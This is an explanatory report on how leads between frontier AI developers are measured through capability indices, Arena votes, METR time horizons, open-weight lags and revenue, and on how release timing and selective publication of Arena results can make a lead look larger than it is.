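# Who is ahead in AI: how developers' leads are measured, overstated and hidden, and how racing affects safety checks

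## What does it mean for one AI developer to be ahead of another?

A few companies build *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The US companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, and China has several serious competitors. Journalists, investors, governments and the companies themselves often rank these developers, mostly by the models the public can use and by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

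The rankings matter for safety as well as for sales. Before a developer uses or releases a model, it normally carries out safety checks, which are tests, safeguards and reviews meant to catch dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. A company that thinks a rival is about to overtake it has a reason to spend less time on these checks. *Race dynamics* is the usual term for incentives like this, where each developer's best choice depends on how close its rivals are. Whether the company is right about its rival depends partly on what "ahead" means, and people use the word for several things.

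### From training run to release

Developers make a frontier model in stages. The first is pretraining, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data. A model's *pretraining loss* is its average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Developers usually also use other kinds of training after pretraining, such as having the model imitate worked examples. Staff test the model and often use it in their work before anyone outside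 can. Before Anthropic launched a new model in November 2026, its engineers had used it for software migrations they could not otherwise have done, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

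An *internal model* is one that the company that trained it uses but has not made available to the public. The *release lag* is the time between a model becoming usable inside the company and its public release. Some internal models are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) covers this possibility as well as the more familiar one, internal use followed by release. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their big models private and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them.

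Writers disagree about whether "internal deployment" covers only models that the public cannot use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) prefers to define it by the work the model does, such as AI research or generating training data, so a publicly available model could count too. Models available only inside a company make developers harder to compare, because outsiders cannot test them. They also affect later models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, since a company can use its strongest system to speed up work on the next one.

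### Four kinds of lead

Most public talk of a lead is about **the best released model**, which is what matters to a customer choosing a product. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for roughly a year on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which estimates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it at the end of March 2025. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini sixteen days later, according to the release dates Epoch AI lists.

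**The best internal model** matters more for what a company can do next. The two need not coincide: OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 while keeping back a model with stronger mathematical skills, as Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, pointed out. Nor does a ranking of released models carry over to internal ones. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reproduces scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. Anthropic's newest internal model has 186.3, and for OpenAI's there is no score, so on this scale nobody can say which company is ahead behind closed doors. (Even the public comparison is a little uneven, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.)

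Developers also differ in their **rate of improvement**, so one that is behind today can still be gaining. If it trails by 6 index points but improves by 20 points a year while the leader improves by 14, it draws level in a year. Rates can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Someone comparing OpenAI with its rivals in December 2025 would have had little reason to expect the acceleration.

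The figure of seven applies only to pretraining, and the capability index shows no speed-up of that size. Better pretraining does not guarantee a better finished model. By the figures in 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902. Yet o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. The difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's curve as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. A company could therefore lead in pretraining and trail in everything users notice, or the other way round.

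Finally, a developer can be ahead in **resources**, meaning computing power, money and staff. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates of computing power at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Google owned about five million and Meta about 2.3 million, but both also need chips for other work, such as recommending posts and videos, and Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, had more computing power available than OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks these five probably had more computing power than any other developer, but cautions that they don't necessarily have the best models.

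The developer with the most computing power does not always have the best models. Google had more computing power than any other firm in the world, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged its models to be behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's at agentic coding, meaning programming that a model does largely by itself. Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented and was offering top researchers enormous pay packages, but it was still trying to catch up. Anthropic's reported bill for cloud computing in 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's, yet less than a year later its released model scored higher, at least on Anthropic's own index. By then the difference in resources had also shrunk. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's president had testified that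 his company would spend $50 billion on computing over the whole year.

Staff numbers are getting harder to interpret because the models now do part of the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if it was half that, a developer with better internal models would have an advantage similar to having more staff, and employee counts would not show it.

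### Months and capability

People measure a lead in two ways. A *time lead* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, or how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A *capability lead* is the difference between their levels on the same day. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been on average four months behind the best closed models. The average capability difference over that period was 8 index points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

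The link between the two is simple:

capability gap = rate of progress × time lag

The rate here is the leader's average rate over the period of the lag. Before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the top of the index rose by 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a three-month lead meant a gap of 1.5 points. Since September 2024 it has risen by 14 points a year, and the same lead means a gap of 3.5 points. If progress doubled in speed again, to 28 points a year, the capability gap would double to 7 points, even though the lead would still be three months.

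Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, with the change coming in about April 2024. So being "six months behind" meant a smaller gap in capability in 2023 than it does now. Faster progress also means that the same gap in points takes fewer months to close. A gap of 3.5 points took seven months to close at the old rate, takes three months at the later one and would take six weeks at 28 points a year. Someone who counts only months could conclude that developers were getting closer when the difference between their models had stayed the same.

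At the trend rates of their periods, GPT-4's one-year lead amounted to roughly 6 points of capability, and o1's lead of just over three months amounted to roughly 3.5 to 4. GPT-4's lead was therefore more than three times as long as o1's but less than twice as large in capability.

This arithmetic assumes that progress is smooth, but it is not. The open-weight figure of eight points in four months works out to 24 points a year, well above 14. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or averages over a few large jumps may not divide neatly. Either way, the relation is useful for estimating orders of magnitude and the direction of change, but its decimal places mean very little.

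A deeper problem with measuring leads in capability is that capability, unlike time, has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale was set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get 130 and GPT-5 would get 150, but 13 and 15 would have worked just as well. Epoch AI describes a value on the index, taken alone, as "an abstract number". The choice of scale is harmless, since rescaling stretches every gap by the same factor. But the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the curve Epoch AI assumes between ability and benchmark scores. A different curve could leave the models in much the same order while moving some closer together and others further apart. Raw percentages don't solve this problem. A model that goes from 40% to 50% on a mathematics test has probably picked up the easier of the remaining questions, so the next ten points may take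 a much bigger improvement.

Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can depend on whether gains are counted as amounts added or as multiples, and neither way of counting is wrong. One popular measure of a model's ability is how long a person would need to do the software tasks it can complete. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. The second year added about seven times as many hours as the first, but task length grew 22-fold in the first year and only eightfold in the second.

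"Twice the capability gap" means twice as many points on a chosen scale, which may not matter twice as much in practice. Changing the scale affects the order of models much less than the distances between them, although the order can depend on which tasks are chosen. A model at the top of an index may also not be competent at a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

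### What release dates do to a lead

Time leads also have a weakness, which is that they depend on which event is chosen to date. Outsiders can usually date only the release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what a model can do when it is released or shortly afterwards. The public may never learn what an internal model can do.

Suppose developer A finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 6. Developer B finishes an equally capable model in month 3 and releases it in month 4. A was three months ahead. Outsiders see B's model arrive first, followed two months later by one from A that is no better, and they conclude that B is two months ahead. This *apparent gap*, the difference visible from released models and published scores, differs from the true one by exactly the difference between the two release lags:

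apparent lead of A = true lead of A − (A's release lag − B's release lag)

With the numbers above, that is 3 − (6 − 1) = −2. Changing only A's release month gives the other possibilities.

| A releases in | A's release lag | What outsiders see | True lead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| month 0 | 0 months | A ahead by 4 months | A by 3 months | gap looks too large |
| month 1 | 1 month | A ahead by 3 months | A by 3 months | none |
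| month 2 | 2 months | A ahead by 2 months | A by 3 months | gap looks too small |
| month 4 | 4 months | a tie | A by 3 months | gap looks too small |
| month 6 | 6 months | B ahead by 2 months | A by 3 months | gap looks reversed |

Judged by release dates, the gap looks too large when the leader waits less time than the follower before releasing its model, and too small when the leader waits somewhat longer. If the leader's extra wait exceeds its true lead, the follower appears to be ahead. With a true lead of three weeks, one extra month of waiting is enough to reverse the order. Secrecy alone doesn't distort the ranking. If both companies waited a year, outsiders would see the right order and the right gap, but a year late.

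OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for about ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which also argues that competition has since made such delays much shorter. The GPT-4 delay included further training and safety work as well as waiting. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before the release. In the example, A may have spent its extra five months on the same kind of work, and outsiders going by release dates would have thought it was the slower company.

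## How do outsiders measure the gap, and how large do they find it?

Outsiders can test only the models they can use, so nearly every public measure of a lead compares released models. Some testers ask people to vote on the models' answers, some pool the results of many benchmarks, and some compare models with human experts on timed tasks. None of these methods measures a lead in months, so analysts have to convert the scores. The conversion works tolerably well for open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by several months, but much less well for the leading companies, where the gaps are often smaller than the errors in the estimates.

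### Ratings from human votes

Arena, a website that used to go by the name LMArena, has its visitors compare models blind. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals which models they were. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. The method assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

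P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that would make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a 10-point lead raises it to 51.4%.

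A 10-point lead is therefore close to a coin toss, and it takes many votes to tell it from a tie. If the two models faced only each other, about 4,600 people would have to vote before the 95% margin of error shrank to the size of that 1.4-point edge. In autumn 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Arena's board for AI agents, but the marketing-software company Improvado pointed out that their error bars overlapped, so the order could have been due to chance.

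Votes also measure what people like, which isn't quite the same as capability. A visitor who can't check a proof may pick the clearer or friendlier answer. A single rating hides differences between subjects. If people prefer one model for code and another for letters, the ranking depends on how many requests are for each. Developers can also tune their models to win votes.

### Capability indices

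Epoch AI's index avoids voters and starts from benchmark results. The difficulty is that no benchmark suits both old and new models, and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI handles this with a curve of the same shape as Arena's, in which the benchmark takes the place of the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI assigns each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. It estimates all of these together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale, because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

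On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and models at 160, 170, 180 and 190 should score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The same 10-point difference in capability changes the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark's range but only 3 near the top. An index therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks, or its estimates of the best models will rest on tiny differences in score.

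Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its index scores by randomly resampling its benchmark results and refitting the index each time. In its data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a confidence interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 (154.4 to 164.9) and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). The intervals overlap almost entirely, which makes the order look a bit less certain than it is, because some of the error moves all the models' scores up or down together. Even so, a difference of two points is weak evidence that one model is ahead.

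Scores can also change long after a model's release, because new benchmark results change the fit. In October 2025 Epoch AI scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.4 in its best setting, nearly 8 points behind GPT-5. By May 2026 Sonnet 4.5 had 147.2, less than 3 points behind GPT-5, which was fixed at 150. The gap shrank by more than half without either company doing anything, though some of the change may come from Epoch AI's switch from a score for each setting to one score for each model.

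Something similar happened at the top of the index in autumn 2026. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Fable 5.1 had 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's two-point revision was as large as Astra's earlier lead over it.

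Lee's breakdown by subject is more informative than the overall ranking. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks, a record, but its 164 on software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a company that wants help with programming could therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the index about which developer was ahead.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes another widely used index, which averages the results of its own set of evaluations. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on this index, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had promised to publish the model's weights within two weeks, so a model about to become open-weight was ahead of the newest Google model and every OpenAI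 model on the index. That autumn, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on this index, Astra narrowly led on another, and Fable led among Arena's voters by a difference within the margin of error.

### Time horizons

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

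METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. One of the harder tasks asks for custom graphics-chip code for a trading program, without breaking any of the program's functions. Human programmers need about eight hours for it, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

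chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

A model has a one-half chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon will therefore fail about half the tasks that take a person two hours, and it will also fail some five-minute tasks. METR's paper found that the horizon for 80% success was roughly one-fifth as long as the horizon for 50%. On a curve with that slope, a model would succeed at about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

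Time horizons are useful for measuring leads because they have grown at a fairly steady rate. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the doubling time as four months. A model with half the leader's horizon is one doubling behind, which would be seven months at the slower pace and four at the faster one.

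But equal multiples don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer whose models were in the 2-to-30-minute range would have seemed to improve unusually fast.

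The human times are also uncertain, because some come from only a few attempts and some are estimates for tasks that nobody finished. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes every model's horizon by about the same factor has little effect on comparisons between developers, but it matters a lot when judging whether a model can do a week's work.

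METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or lead it to skip releases. The current top model on its chart may therefore just be the strongest one METR has had time to test.

### From a score to a number of months

Analysts turn scores into a time lead by finding the leader's first model that reached the follower's best score and counting the days between the two models' releases. Open-weight models are the best-documented case because anyone can test them and many people do.

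*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule to a version of Artificial Analysis's index designed for comparisons over time, because the company changes the evaluations in its main index. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

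For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the random samples. This gave an average lag of four months. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

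The 5% rule favors the follower, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the best estimate for the open model to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The longer lag implies progress of 16 index points a year rather than 24, much closer to the trend of 14.

Another method is to divide the gap in points by the rate of progress, but unlike looking up dates, this requires an accurate estimate of the rate. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap is about seven months. In November 2026, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (reported by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Applying that interval to the 14-point rate would put the same gap at about two to five months.

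In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, with a gap of about 7 points. The later estimate of the average lag is a month longer, but it covers only five months, while the earlier one covers almost three years, so a run of closed releases early in 2026 could account for the difference.

Government institutes have made similar comparisons with their own tests. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and was similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in cybersecurity. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched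 closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months, in an estimate dated 16 October 2026.

| Measured by | Date | Subject | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
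| Epoch AI | average, January 2023 to October 2025 | general | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | average, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's release, June 2026 | general | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's release, June 2026 | cybersecurity | about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
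| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 4 November 2026 | general | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | general | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because people measure it at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later, although its score had not changed. The follower's lag grows by one day every day between releases, then drops with the next release. An estimate made on the day of a big open release will therefore show a smaller gap than an average over several months.

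This probably explains much of the disagreement about cybersecurity. AISI counted back from the open model's release. Epoch AI compared the best open model available in October, GLM-5.3, with closed models from six to seven months before. But GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed it. If Epoch AI counted back from October, its figure includes at least eight weeks after GLM-5.3's release. Without those weeks, the lag would be around four or five months, which is within AISI's range.

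The choice of benchmarks matters more, and it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was measured on each benchmark as the time between the first closed model passing a given score and the first open model doing so. Epoch AI also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It suggests that their developers work harder to raise their scores on the public ones.

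Two other factors could make the gap on private tests look too large. People who run these tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions from leaking to the developer, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. A few closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private questions. Still, a lag of four months on public tests is best read as a lower estimate, and the true figure for general ability in 2026 was probably between five and nine months.

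The lag can also differ by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about furniture assembly, a test of spatial understanding based on 60 photographs. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity than in general ability. A developer can concentrate on one area, and an average across skills hides this.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular period. Early models fail nearly all of a modern test, while modern models pass nearly all of an old one. Indices get round this by linking tests through the models that took both, but the links are only as reliable as that set of models.

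### When models outgrow the tests

A test stops being useful for ranking once the best models pass almost all of it, which testers call saturation. In the made-up example above, two models 10 points apart scored 95% and 98%, and a few badly worded questions could hide a difference that small. Saturation mostly makes leads look too small, because the leader's score has little room to rise.

METR's time horizons became very imprecise early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Its top is more than 12 times its bottom, or about three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. With that much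 uncertainty, it would be impossible to rank rival models whose capabilities are only a few months apart.

The result can depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so succeeding at one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. Changing the task set can also shift the comparison between models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. This changed the ratio between the two estimates by about 40%, or roughly two months of progress at the recent pace, even though most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

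In November METR published a larger revision. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The models kept improving on work that a computer can check automatically, but they did much worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

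Harder tests create new measurement problems. If every model produces a useless design, the task separates the models no better than one they all pass. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so testers have to estimate how long people would take on more of them. Open-ended work needs human judges, who are slow and don't always agree. Testers can keep extending the scale, but each extension tends to cost more and give a less certain answer about who is ahead.

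### Benchmarks and real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on 11 tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the context they needed and use the right tools. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, with an average of 65%.

When Hong reported on the next versions in November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, even though people at Epoch who graded the models' work by hand saw a clear difference.

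The result deserves some weight because the test is much closer to what an employer would want to know. But the test is small. If the November comparison used the same 11 tasks and weighted them equally, each was worth about 9 points of the average, so succeeding completely rather than failing completely on two tasks would be enough to produce the gap. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and another employer might get a different ranking.

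In the same month, another group (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law, finance and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though the group thought it was bad at software engineering. Lee had found the same weakness in its predecessor, so Astra's relative trouble with software is probably real. It is still unclear which of the two models is better at work in general, and the answer may well depend on the kind of work.

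How much a lead matters also depends on how well benchmarks reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons calculated from Epoch AI's index with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the calculated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a developer could double its lead on METR's scale and notice a much smaller difference in its own laboratories.

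### Revenue

Some people use revenue as a measure of who is ahead. The idea is reasonable: customers try the models on their own work and pay for the ones that help, and no developer can train a model on all of its customers' problems in advance. Cloutier and colleagues credited skill at coding and at long independent tasks with taking Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. (Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

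But accounting methods can change how companies rank by revenue. In September 2026 several outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. The next month Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's own figure was about $50 billion. The higher figure included an adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

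Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer receives $80 either way, but it can record $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, or only $80 in revenue. With $70 billion in revenue, OpenAI appears slightly ahead of Anthropic, and with $50 billion it appears well behind. The figure that the press had to correct was the better one for this comparison, provided the adjustment was accurate, because it counted partner sales the way Anthropic does.

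Even when companies use the same accounting methods, revenue depends on prices, sales staff, consumer subscriptions and whether the company has enough chips to serve its customers. It also lags behind capability because businesses take time to switch suppliers. Revenue is a particularly poor measure for open-weight models, which people can run without paying the developer. Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March, and much of the money went to the companies running the models. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing directly from that model, however far ahead the developer was.

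## How can a lead be made to look larger than it is?

Developers choose which version of a model to test, which benchmarks and settings to use, and which results to publish, and each choice can make their lead look larger. Luck in a test hurts a developer as often as it helps, but these choices tend to favor the developer.

Most of these choices are ordinary salesmanship, and some have good technical reasons. A company is being deceptive when it leads people to believe something it knows is false, such as that a score belongs to the model it is selling. Outsiders can rarely prove what a company knew, but they can check whether it published enough for a careful reader to work out what it compared.

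### Publishing only the best score

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model and enters each of them on Arena under a code name. Ratings based on a limited number of votes include some random error, so the ten ratings will differ. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high. The developer can release the top-rated version and withdraw the rest, gaining those points without improving the model.

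In general:

expected excess = standard deviation of the luck × average highest value among N draws from a standard bell curve

That average highest value is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | Chance of ranking above an equally good rival with one entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 67% |
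| 10 | 15 points | 91% |
| 27 | 20 points | 96% |
| 50 | 22 points | 98% |

The last column can be worked out by simple counting. If one developer owns ten of eleven equally good entries, it has a ten in eleven chance of owning the top one. An extra 20 points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to only 53%. No user would notice that difference, but it is enough to decide who comes first.

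Meta tested 27 private models on Arena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and another 16 on Arena's separate board for images, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines records of two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,800 matchups from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta and ten to Google. The conference version of the paper adds that the developer with 27 private variants then published one, which took second place.

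These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their developer. The counts also cover only three months, which happened to include Meta's big launch. But private testing was clearly common. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena, as Arena was then called, counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside just over 400 public models.

How much Meta could have gained is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants of differing quality raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in their paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for ten variants. The 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among the variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and put the real effect at around 11 points after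 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper gives an excess of 17.7 points. The exact answer is about 14, roughly midway between the two sides. The paper's figure is too high because its formula multiplies the standard deviation by √(2 ln N), an approximation that overestimates the excess when N, the number of variants, is this small. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula would give 21 points for ten variants and 26 for 27.

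So a 50-point gain at that number of votes can't come from luck alone, but it can come from real differences between the variants. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will come out about 47 points above the average, and about 43 of those points are real and would remain after any number of further votes. LMArena considers this a benefit, since the site helps developers find their best model. But "best" here means most liked by Arena's voters, and a developer with a single entry has to guess which of its candidates that is. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test several versions and choose among them.

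The team also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is probably true, but a developer that published only the higher-scoring copy would still have ranked above those four models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

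Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer matchups than its rivals. LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

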